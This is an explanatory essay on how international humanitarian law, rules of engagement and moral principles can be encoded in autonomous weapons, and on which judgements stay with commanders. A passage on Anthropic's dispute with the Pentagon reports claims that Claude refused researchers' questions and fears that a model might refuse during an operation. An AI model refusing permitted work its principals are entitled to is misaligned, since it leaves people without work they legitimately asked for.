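# Encoding international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and moral principles in autonomous weapons

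## Autonomous weapons and the three kinds of norm they are asked to follow

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a human carrying out those steps. Three kinds of norm bear on how such a weapon should behave. International humanitarian law (IHL), which many lawyers call the law of armed conflict, is the treaty and customary law that governs conduct in war. Rules of engagement (ROE) are a state's or command's orders on when, where and how its own forces may use force. A moral principle is a standard of right conduct that binds us whether or not a state or commander has issued it. Engineers have to turn at least some of these norms into software, and reviewers have to judge whether they did so properly. The three kinds overlap a good deal (all of them forbid shooting a prisoner), but they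 can't simply be merged into one list, because they differ in who may change them and in what a breach entails, and they sometimes conflict over the same target.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous usually depends on what it does after activation, whatever technology it uses. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, a person switches the weapon on and its sensors then measure things such as heat, movement, shape, speed or weight. When the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it does not choose which object or person triggers the strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where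 it will happen.

Nothing in that description requires artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because it has a sensor (a pressure plate) and a crude target profile (enough weight). So does a close-in weapon system, the radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, when it runs in automatic mode. Fairly simple rule-based software can compare an object's speed and heading with fixed values and fire. The ICRC also counts the active protection systems that intercept projectiles, as well as certain loitering munitions, which wait in the air until they find a target. Armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who watches and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC calls their consequences unacceptable. A drone that steers itself but leaves the choice of target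 and the decision to fire to a person is not an autonomous weapon by this description, however much AI it uses.

The United States uses much the same test. Its Directive 3000.09 covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on the machine's sophistication.

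Some scholars find this definition far too wide. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that on a literal reading it covers combat dogs, and even a chatbot that picks out foreign users and posts propaganda at them. They also criticise narrower definitions. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood reply that a weapon able to rewrite its own rules could never pass the testing the law requires, so the definition settles the question of legality in advance. This objection is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition than against some other demanding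 ones, because the wording Lundgren and Wood quote makes rule-changing optional, and many testable machines change their internal states.

Other disputes are about single words. In September 2025, diplomats discussing these weapons at the United Nations were working from a draft definition that read "select and engage". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the word "identify" became one of the most debated points of the week. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the governmental experts' group, had "identify, select, and engage". Each verb joined by "and" adds a condition, so a weapon might escape the definition if a person does the identifying and the weapon does the rest. The draft partly guards against this by providing that a weapon is not excluded merely because a human sets the parameters of the target. A Senate bill in the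 U.S. Congress has "identify, select, or engage", so a single function is enough.

The experts' 2026 wording added a reference to loss of life. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that this depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. Lundgren and Wood object that the wording therefore covers systems built only to hit objects, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

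A reviewer also has to decide what counts as part of the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the American definition should cover software that assigns targets to a whole fleet as well as the drone that carries the explosive. Whatever the merits of that policy, a reviewer who examines only the munition may miss the software that chooses the target.

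The broad functional test is better for encoding norms because a landmine and an AI-guided drone raise the same difficulty. In both cases, someone has to judge the strike before its circumstances exist.

### From sensor reading to force

Control logic is the part of a system's software that decides which of the actions open to it may be carried out. It sits near the end of a chain, which is easiest to follow in a simplified missile-defence gun on a ship:

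1. Sensing: the radar picks up a fast object, low over the water, heading for the ship.
2. Classification: software compares the readings with its target profiles and attaches a label, often with a degree of confidence, say "anti-ship missile, 0.97".
3. Proposed action: fire at the object.
4. Check: the control logic tests the proposal against its constraints, which are machine-readable conditions that forbid, require or permit an action. Is the object inside the sector the operator opened? Is a friendly aircraft in the line of fire? Has the operator pressed "hold"?
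5. Action: the gun fires, holds, or refers the matter to a person.

In a landmine, the whole chain happens as one event, with no check. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that makes the check a separate component between the proposal and the trigger.

A check is only as reliable as its inputs. If the constraint is "never fire on an ambulance" and the classifier labels an ambulance as an army truck, the check will allow the attack, the log will contain a compliant decision, and the weapon will destroy the ambulance. Much of the difficulty in encoding norms is of this kind. A rule may be easy to write but depend on a fact that no sensor measures.

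Norms can also enter at points other than the automatic check, as the duty to spare civilians shows. At the design stage, engineers can restrict the target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British weapons-policy group Article 36, defines this as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. If the profile fits only incoming missiles, the weapon cannot select a pedestrian, though it may still hit one by accident. At the planning stage, a commander can limit where the weapon operates, for how long, against which types of target and for how many engagements. The GGE on LAWS draft names all four limits. Planners can also put up a fence, which requires no software. At the moment of use, the automatic check applies and the operator can switch the weapon off.

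A limit fixed at design is hard to get around but cannot adapt to circumstances on the day, while a check at the moment of use can adapt if the sensors detect those circumstances and there is time. The ICRC puts most emphasis on the stages before launch. It holds that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is feasible only if they have kept the range of possible strikes small.

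### International humanitarian law

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Four of its protections matter most for an autonomous weapon.

Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Article 50 requires the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. Intent can determine whether a civilian keeps this protection. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain stays protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not, although the two thefts look the same on camera. Objects can also change status. A tank is a military objective by nature, but the ICRC's *Working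 Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which may become a military objective while it carries soldiers and a civilian object again once they get off.

Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) bans an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the rule depends on expectations before the attack, the outcome does not by itself show whether the attack broke the rule.

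Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, as long as they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. This protection can begin within seconds. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire, two movements that may be almost identical in sensor data.

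### Rules of engagement

A soldier's own command issues ROE for a particular operation. They are usually stricter than the law, for reasons that may have little to do with it, such as keeping an ally content, avoiding escalation or preserving a bridge the army will need. They cannot authorise what IHL forbids. The US military treats ROE as a separate requirement. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon must comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and applicable ROE.

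Soldiers often carry ROE on a card. Here is an invented one, for a unit that operates an autonomous weapon over a valley:

- You may engage military vehicles in Area North between 06:00 and 18:00.
- Do not engage anything within 500 metres of the bridge.
- Before you engage a vehicle that is moving away from the front, obtain the brigade commander's approval for that engagement.
- Report every engagement to brigade within ten minutes.

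IHL contains no 500-metre rule and no closing time at 18:00. Next week's card may have neither.

### Moral principles

Moral principles have no official text, and philosophers disagree about most of them. Three principles come up often in arguments about killing in war.

Necessity, in its moral sense, forbids killing someone if a less harmful course would achieve the same legitimate end, or if the death would achieve nothing. Another moral principle, the doctrine of double effect, distinguishes harm a person intends from harm a person merely foresees. Under this doctrine, a commander who shells an ammunition depot, knowing that a family next door may die, is judged differently from one who shells the family to break the garrison's morale, even if the same people die. The doctrine still requires a good enough reason for the foreseen harm.

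The last principle is respect for persons, which in the debate on autonomous weapons usually means that a human being should make any decision to end a human life, recognise the target as a human being, and answer for the decision. One objection is that a gunner who fires at map coordinates never sees his victims either, so the principle may condemn much of ordinary warfare unless it is stated more narrowly. A person who judges weapons by their results would first ask whether the machine kills fewer bystanders than the gunner.

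Law and morality are connected. The GGE on LAWS draft repeats the Martens clause, an old treaty formula under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. The clause refers to morality without specifying its content. The ICRC leaves ethics out of its legal analysis but adds that states must address the ethical concerns as well as the legal requirements.

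### Prohibition, obligation and permission

Whatever their origin, norms that guide action mostly take one of three forms. A prohibition forbids an action, such as attacking a soldier who has surrendered. An obligation requires an action, such as canceling an attack once it is apparent that the target is civilian. A permission allows but does not require an action, such as engaging military vehicles in Area North.

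Logicians define prohibition and permission in terms of obligation. If O(*a*) means "*a* is obligatory", then *a* is forbidden when O(not-*a*) holds and permitted when it does not. These definitions can lead a programmer into two mistakes. One is to write software that fires whenever firing is permitted, which turns "may" into "must". Neither the law nor the rules of engagement card does that. The other is to treat actions that no rule mentions the same way under every set of norms. The definition permits anything that no rule forbids, and an attacker's lawyer reasons roughly this way about much of IHL. But a command may well want its card read the opposite way, so that any action the card does not authorise is forbidden. The programmer has to pick a default for each set of norms, because one default for all of them will probably be wrong somewhere.

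### One truck, three answers

It is 11:30 in the valley, and both governments have announced a ceasefire for noon. The weapon is active over Area North. It detects an enemy army truck and classifies it correctly. The truck is carrying six soldiers away from the front, over open ground, with no civilians for miles and the bridge well out of range. None of the soldiers has surrendered or been wounded. May the weapon strike?

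IHL permits the strike but does not require it. The truck is a military objective and the soldiers are combatants. Driving away is not surrendering, and the ceasefire has not begun. Destroying an army vehicle still brings a military advantage, since the ceasefire could fail. The proportionality rule does not prohibit the strike, because it would cause no civilian harm.

Under the card, the unit must obtain the brigade commander's approval before attacking, because the truck is moving away from the front. The weapon must hold fire until that approval comes.

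Under the principle of necessity, the six men should not be killed. They threaten nobody at present and will very likely be out of the war in half an hour, so killing them gains little that waiting would not. The commander's approval would satisfy the card but would not answer this objection. Someone who accepts the same principle but expects the ceasefire to collapse by evening could still judge the killing necessary, because the truck might then supply soldiers.

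## Finding where each rule gets its authority

The three answers about the truck came from a treaty, a card issued by brigade, and a moral argument that no authority issued. Engineers usually receive such rules unsorted, in a single requirements list where "do not fire on anyone who surrenders" appears next to "do not fire within 500 metres of the bridge". They therefore first need to establish the source of any proposed instruction.

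We can test where most instructions get their authority by asking whether anything would still forbid the action if whoever issued the instruction withdrew it. If brigade deletes the line about the bridge, the weapon may fire there, provided the strike is otherwise lawful. If brigade deletes the line about surrender, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I still protects the soldier with his hands up, and a commander who has him shot commits a war crime. Even if states repealed Article 41, most of us would still think it wrong to shoot him, because the treaty rule is based on a moral principle.

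People can sort rules by the source of their authority without much effort. In *LAWS and the Law* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), Schieman (2022) recalls that as a child he could easily tell his parents' orders, which carried a threat of punishment, from the rules of a game he had chosen to play. He argues that such differences are hard to represent in a computer model, so a weapon's designers have to spell out distinctions that soldiers grasp by intuition.

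| | International humanitarian law | Rules of engagement | Moral principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | States, by treaty and by practice they accept as law | A government or military command | Nobody issues them; people argue for them |
| Whom they bind | Every party to the conflict, and individuals | The forces under that command | Everyone, if the principle is sound |
| Who may change or waive them | States, by treaty or new practice; no commander | The issuing authority or its superiors; subordinates may usually only tighten them | Nobody, though argument can change what people believe |
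| Whether allies share them | Custom mostly; treaties only if each ally has joined | Only where allies agree on them | In part; soldiers in one army disagree too |
| Whether they are public | Yes | Usually not | Yes, but without an official text |
| What follows from a breach | State responsibility; war-crimes liability for serious violations | Military discipline | Blame |

*The Handbook of International Humanitarian Law* states that IHL applies equally to all parties, whichever of them started the war. ROE bind only one side, and most governments keep the details secret because, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, an enemy could exploit a force's self-imposed limits. An outside reviewer can therefore compare a weapon's legal constraints with a published text but may never see the orders behind its other constraints.

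The last row of the table also does not separate state responsibility from individual criminal responsibility. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, but a person can generally be convicted of a war crime only if they acted with intent or knowledge. If a commander deploys a weapon after careless testing and it destroys a school, his state may owe reparation even if no court could convict him of a war crime.

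### How law, policy and the mission shape ROE

At Bunker Hill in 1775, an American officer supposedly told his men not to shoot until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a textbook on the law of armed conflict, offers this order as a possible early rule of engagement and stresses that rules of engagement are not international humanitarian law. Such an order makes a volley more effective, but no law of war required the militiamen to wait.

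Military staffs draft modern ROE. The fullest public description of the process is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which officers and lawyers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted for use by any country. It recommends a planning cell led by operations staff, with help from legal and policy advisers. The cell picks rules from a numbered menu and fills in the blanks (ranges, weapon types, nationalities), and a national authority or the governing body of an international organisation approves the result. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a similar guide to drafting national and multinational ROE.

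Rules of engagement can serve policy, operational and legal purposes, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for US Army lawyers. For policy reasons, a government may put certain targets off limits to influence world opinion. For operational reasons, it may withhold a weapon to avoid provoking escalation, or limit troops on a training exercise to self-defence. It may also repeat a legal prohibition so that soldiers remember it. Lawyers help to write the rules, but under the handbook commanders are ultimately responsible for them.

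Any of these purposes could explain the 500-metre restriction around the bridge. The host government may have asked for it, the army may need to cross next week, or the bridge may be a protected monument. The card doesn't include a reason, so the engineer has to ask. If brigade deleted the line, a legal rule would remain only if the reason was the bridge's protected status.

The level of command that issued the rule also matters. The Secretary of Defense approves the US standing rules of engagement, and the Department of Defense (2023) released the 2005 version with the classified parts removed. Commanders below him may add restrictions but must notify him when they restrict rules he has approved. Certain weapons and tactics need his permission or that of a combatant commander, the officer in charge of a whole theatre. In the Sanremo system, a named commander can "retain" a rule, so that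 nobody may use it until he explicitly approves. The brigade commander's approval for vehicles moving away from the front is a rule of this kind. A rule's label should therefore name the officer who can lift the constraint, rather than read only "ROE".

The two systems also differ on what commanders may do when the ROE do not address a measure. In the Sanremo handbook, Cole and colleagues take what they call a restrictive approach, under which commanders must assume that they have no authority for the measure beyond self-defence. The American standing rules are permissive and let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has reserved or restricted it. If a programmer applied the Sanremo default to an American order, the weapon would withhold force that the commander thinks is available, and the opposite mistake would produce strikes that nobody authorised.

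### Stricter than the law, never looser

Policy may forbid some actions that the law allows, but, as Cole and colleagues state, it gives a commander no legal authority to use force outside the law. A command can lift only the restrictions it could itself have imposed, just as a father who lets his daughter stay out until midnight does not lift the town's curfew. If *L* is the set of actions IHL permits and *R* the set the ROE permit, the unit may take only the actions in both sets, *L* ∩ *R*. An order to take an action in *R* but outside *L* is unlawful, even if it appears on an official ROE card.

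Limits on civilian harm are the usual example of rules stricter than the law. Some governments set a limit on incidental harm well below what the proportionality rule permits. They may raise that limit later, but not above what the law allows.

It can be hard to tell whether a rule stays within the law. Schieman describes counter-insurgency campaigns in which ROE often let soldiers engage unmarked vehicles that seemed to be used for life-saving medical care. The vehicles carried neither the red cross nor the red crescent, which the First Geneva Convention of 1949 makes the emblems of medical services. He regards such rules as legally justifiable but hard to reconcile with the emblem's moral purpose, and notes that fighters often used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.

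His legal conclusion is too broad. The emblem helps soldiers recognise a medical vehicle but does not create its protection, and a civilian car remains a civilian object without any marking. The wounded inside are also protected, as long as they do not fight. A vehicle collecting rifles after a firefight may well be a military objective, because of the rifles. An engineer who coded the rule as "no emblem, therefore permitted" could cite a genuine order, but the rule would permit more than the law allows.

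The same limit applies to political promises. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told generals assembled at Quantico, Virginia, that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". He approves the standing rules, so he could drop geographic limits, delegate approvals to junior officers or accept more incidental harm than his predecessors did, but he could not make it lawful to shoot prisoners. A speech is not an order either, so until a competent commander issues new rules, the old ones bind the unit and the settings of its weapons should stay as they are. After that, the engineer changes the constraints that came from the command but not the legal ones.

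### Self-defence

The authority to act in self-defence does not come from the card. Under the US standing rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, and according to the *Operational Law Handbook*, imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. Limits on force for the mission do not restrict this right. If a gunner on the retreating truck opens fire on the unit, the unit can fire back without waiting for brigade's approval.

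Other armies treat self-defence differently. Cole and colleagues report that some countries consider defending one's unit a right but not a duty, that some let higher authority restrict it, and that some do not treat self-defence as a matter for ROE at all. Even the American rules let a unit commander limit self-defence by individual members. In a coalition, the same "return fire" setting could be a legal right for one contingent and a revocable permission for another.

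The word "proportional" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. In self-defence it means no more force than the threat requires, whereas IHL proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A single shell might be the least force that will stop a sniper and still be unlawful because of the harm it would do to families in his building.

Soldiers confuse self-defence with the general law of war. In a war, forces may attack people because they are enemy fighters. Under American ROE, once a force is declared "hostile", units may engage its members without waiting for a hostile act, unless they are surrendering or hors de combat. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes the widespread belief that self-defence is the legal basis for using force in armed conflict to imprecise definitions in the standing rules. Colonel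 Gary Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, calls for recalibrating the use-of-force rules. The confusion matters for software because a test for hostile intent is legally relevant only in some engagements.

The unclassified American rules of engagement give the right of self-defence to commanders and service members. An unmanned vehicle has no life to protect and no such right of its own, although shots at it may count as a hostile act, because the definition covers force against US forces and designated property. The authority is easier to identify for a ship's missile-defence gun, which protects a crew. Each shot rests on the commander's right to defend the unit, which the commander exercised in advance by switching the gun on.

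### Orders a soldier must refuse

A soldier normally has a legal duty to obey orders, but under international law since the Nuremberg trials, that duty does not excuse every crime. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a war crime on orders escapes liability only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The ICRC's study of customary law also lists a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders.

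The "manifestly unlawful" standard is a high bar. In 1958 an Israeli military court convicted border policemen who had shot villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew the villagers had not heard about. The judges wrote that a black flag flies over such an order. A typical targeting order carries no such clear sign of illegality. If a private suspects that the expected civilian harm is excessive but can't see the intelligence, he risks joining an unlawful attack if he obeys and being punished if he refuses and the order proves lawful.

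The law offers no comparable protection to someone who thinks a lawful order immoral. The American *Manual for Courts-Martial* provides that conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot justify disobeying an otherwise lawful order. One reason is that no army could rely on orders that each soldier was free to veto. Another is that immorality is harder to prove than illegality, because a court can compare an order with the text of Article 41, while just war theorists disagree about who may be killed in war at all. If the brigade commander approves the strike on the truck at 11:40, an operator who thinks the six deaths pointless can object, ask to be relieved, or refuse and accept the punishment. If he fires, the approval protects him legally, but it does not settle whether he acted morally.

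There are exceptions. Many countries recognise conscientious objection, though usually as a way out of military service altogether, and the United States requires an objection to war in any form. Germany went further in 2005, when its Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. The court held that freedom of conscience protected him.

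A machine has no duty to obey and cannot be imprisoned, so none of this applies to it. When control logic blocks an order, who can lift the block should depend on whose rule it enforces. The officer who owns a rule on the rules of engagement card should be able to lift a block based on it, but no officer should be able to lift one based on the ban on attacking people who surrender. A commander may, however, have better information than the sensors, such as knowing that an apparent ambulance is a rocket launcher with a false marking. If the design treats this factual correction as a waiver of the law, it will either block a lawful strike or lead operators to believe they can switch off legal limits.

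### Rules with a double or disputed source

Many ROE repeat the law. The *Operational Law Handbook* gives the examples of rules against destroying religious and cultural property and rules to minimise harm to civilians. Such a rule should be labelled with both its sources, the law and the command. Its wording may also differ from the law. For example, IHL protects a mosque unless it becomes a military objective, but an ROE card may read "do not attack mosques". The command can later restore the exception, and the legal protection will remain. Carswell, a former military lawyer who was the ICRC's senior delegate to the armed forces of the United States and Canada, writes that treaty and customary law do not translate easily into coherent ROE, so a reviewer should compare even a card that looks faithful to the law with the treaty.

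Customary law raises a harder problem, since governments disagree about what it contains. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. One disputed example is the presumption in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The United States has not joined the protocol, so the presumption can bind it only as custom. For years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no such presumption. In 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual, which now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An American engineer who coded "if in doubt, hold fire" in 2022 would have had to label it policy. After the revision, the engineer could arguably have labeled the same line law, because the Pentagon had changed its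 position.

The label on a disputed rule should record whose view of the law the rule reflects. A coalition can also avoid the dispute by writing the stricter rule into its rules of engagement, which binds every contingent without any government having to concede the legal point.

The Martens clause blurs the line between law and morality. It first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899 and is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it. For cases the treaties do not cover, the version in Additional Protocol I bases protection on custom, humanity and public conscience. Lawyers read the clause in at least three ways. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that custom still applies where treaties do not. Others use it to interpret doubtful rules in favour of protection. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon that violates them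 is unlawful even if no specific rule forbids it.

Opponents of autonomous weapons rely on the broad reading of the clause when they argue that handing the decision to kill to a machine violates the principles of humanity. But detailed treaty rules already govern attacks, so it is unclear how far the treaties "do not cover" this case. There is also no agreement on how to measure public conscience, whether by opinion polls, United Nations votes or otherwise. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, but it did not ban those weapons on that basis, and no international court has held a weapon unlawful on the clause alone. The interpretive reading seems the safest to build on. An engineer can then use the clause to choose the more cautious reading of a doubtful legal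 constraint, and should label a free-standing principle as moral, with a note that some lawyers think it has legal force.

### A supplier's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over a limit that fits none of the table's three columns went to court. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances in its contract that the American military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. According to AP, Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Talks collapsed, and on 3 March he barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes.

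A supplier's limit starts as a private company's policy and binds the customer only through a contract. The company can change it, and a competitor may have no such limit. The company may set the limit for moral, commercial or safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better technology could remove.

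The Pentagon's case concerns who decides and what happens if the software refuses. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. This is a serious concern for control logic because a commander can lift his own rule during a battle but may be unable to lift a refusal that the supplier trained into the model. However, the evidence is weaker than the department's fear would suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim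 that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

A contract term allowing "any lawful use" also restricts the customer less than it seems to. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the American requirement that such systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also told agencies to write contracts so that no company could prevent the use of an AI system or disable it, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly acted against the policy. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts any lawful policy the Pentagon later adopts. The Pentagon can answer that an elected government, not a vendor, should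 set policy, and that the vendor is free not to sell.

The courts have split, largely because the statutes differ. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation of Anthropic, made under a statute that concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority required no hostile intent because the second statute covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. The dissenting judge would have required malice.

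Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

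On 20 November, with the request still pending, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are wider than the two in AP's account. He also said the department does not use Claude for "war activities", but the military had relied on it during the Iran war, even after the talks broke down.

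## Deciding what software may apply and what people must judge

Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. An engineer who writes "do not attack ambulances" into a weapon may help a commander obey the law, but the commander still owes the duty. If the weapon destroys an ambulance, an investigator will ask what the commander checked before switching it on, and the programmed rule will be only part of the answer.

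Whoever divides the work between people and software has to list the legal questions a strike raises. A person must then answer each question at a point when the answer can still be right.

### Judging early and judging late

Some of these questions should be answered during design, others during planning or at the moment of use. Designers work years before an attack and don't know where it will happen or who the enemy will be. They can set the target profile, how confident the classifier must be before it proposes a strike, and what the weapon does if it loses contact with its operator. Legal review, in which a state examines whether its forces could use a new weapon lawfully, also starts during design.

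The commander who plans the attack must answer most of the questions the law leaves open. He knows the place, the time, the intelligence reports and the purpose of the operation, and nobody can judge how much military advantage destroying a tank would bring without knowing that purpose. The only questions left for the moment of use concern facts that no one could have known earlier, such as a school bus pulling up beside the tank.

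How early a person can make a judgement depends on how long the facts behind it last. Designers can settle that tanks are a legitimate type of target, because a tank will still be a military vehicle in ten years. A judgement that a road is empty of civilians may hold for an hour, while a judgement that a crew is fighting can become false in a second if the crew surrenders.

Governments disagree about how much human judgement can safely move to the early stages. In the machine-made transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate argues that people may exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and activation, without supervising the weapon continuously. Singapore's delegate objects to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. He says an air-defence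 system may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. He is right about air defence, where judging early also adds little risk because an incoming missile over open water will not turn out to be a civilian vehicle. His argument does not apply to a weapon that circles above a road for hours, where people have time to intervene and civilian vehicles may be present.

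### One road, forty minutes

Suppose the unit in the valley expects enemy tanks on the road through Area North one afternoon and wants an autonomous weapon to stop them. People limit the weapon in four ways, and the table shows each limit from design to strike.

| Limit | Fixed at design | Set by the commander | Checked at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Armoured vehicles; no profile that fits a person | Tanks only, because other armoured vehicles may be carrying wounded | Does the object fit the profile? |
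| Area | No engagement without a boundary | Four kilometres of road with no houses | Is the object inside the boundary? |
| Duration | Automatic shutdown when the time runs out | 14:00 to 14:40 | Is there time left? |
| Number of engagements | A counter that the weapon cannot reset | Three | Has the weapon already fired three times? |

Software can answer every question in the last column. The legal reasoning is in the commander's column, and most of it never reaches the weapon. The commander chose 14:40 because a bus uses the road at 15:00. He chose a limit of three strikes because he expects the tank column to turn back after losing three tanks, and because he has assessed the civilian harm he would expect from three strikes on that stretch, but not from ten. The weapon stores the 14:40 limit but has no information about the bus. If the bus comes half an hour early, the weapon can stay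 within all four limits even though the 14:40 limit no longer protects the bus.

It is easy to underestimate how much the risk to civilians grows with the time the weapon is left on. Suppose civilian cars turn onto this stretch at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one appears within *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*T*/10), or about 6% for forty minutes and 70% for twelve hours. The formula assumes that cars arrive independently, but refugees do not, so the true risk could be quite different. Still, a commander may be justified in using the weapon for forty minutes but not in leaving it on all day, even though its software is the same.

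Suppose a tank stops at 14:20 and two men climb out with their hands up. A strike would kill two men who are hors de combat, yet every check passes because the target is a tank inside the boundary and the limits on time and number of engagements have not been reached.

The unit can prepare for this in several ways. It can give an operator a live picture and a "hold" button, with enough delay before each strike for him to use it. It can require a person's approval before the weapon strikes any vehicle that has stopped. If neither is possible, the commander has to judge before launch how likely a surrender is, and not launch the weapon if one is fairly likely. He could also let the software decide whether the men are surrendering, which is the option people seriously disagree about.

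### Who chose the tank?

The governmental experts spent much of their last week on the related question of when a person has chosen the target and the weapon merely carries out that choice. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Norway's delegate would count a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road as one specific group of targets, because the tanks are in the same place at the same time. He would not count three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield as one group, even if the operator had named all three.

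On the last day, the chair put on record an understanding that fits Norway's example. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" is one that the attacking personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category, such as "tanks on this road before 14:40", and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon would have fallen outside that description if an officer had seen a certain column and sent the weapon after it.

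Norway and Brazil also wanted the person to have determined the circumstances of the strike. Singapore replied that nobody can do this in advance, because the weather and the enemy's actions change, and proposed that people take the *anticipated* circumstances into account. Israel's delegate thought that the critical judgement was complete once a person had picked the target. That seems premature, because an officer who picks a column of vehicles at noon may be wrong about it by two o'clock if the enemy has since loaded prisoners onto them. IHL applies to the strike however the weapon is labelled.

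### Could software apply the law well enough?

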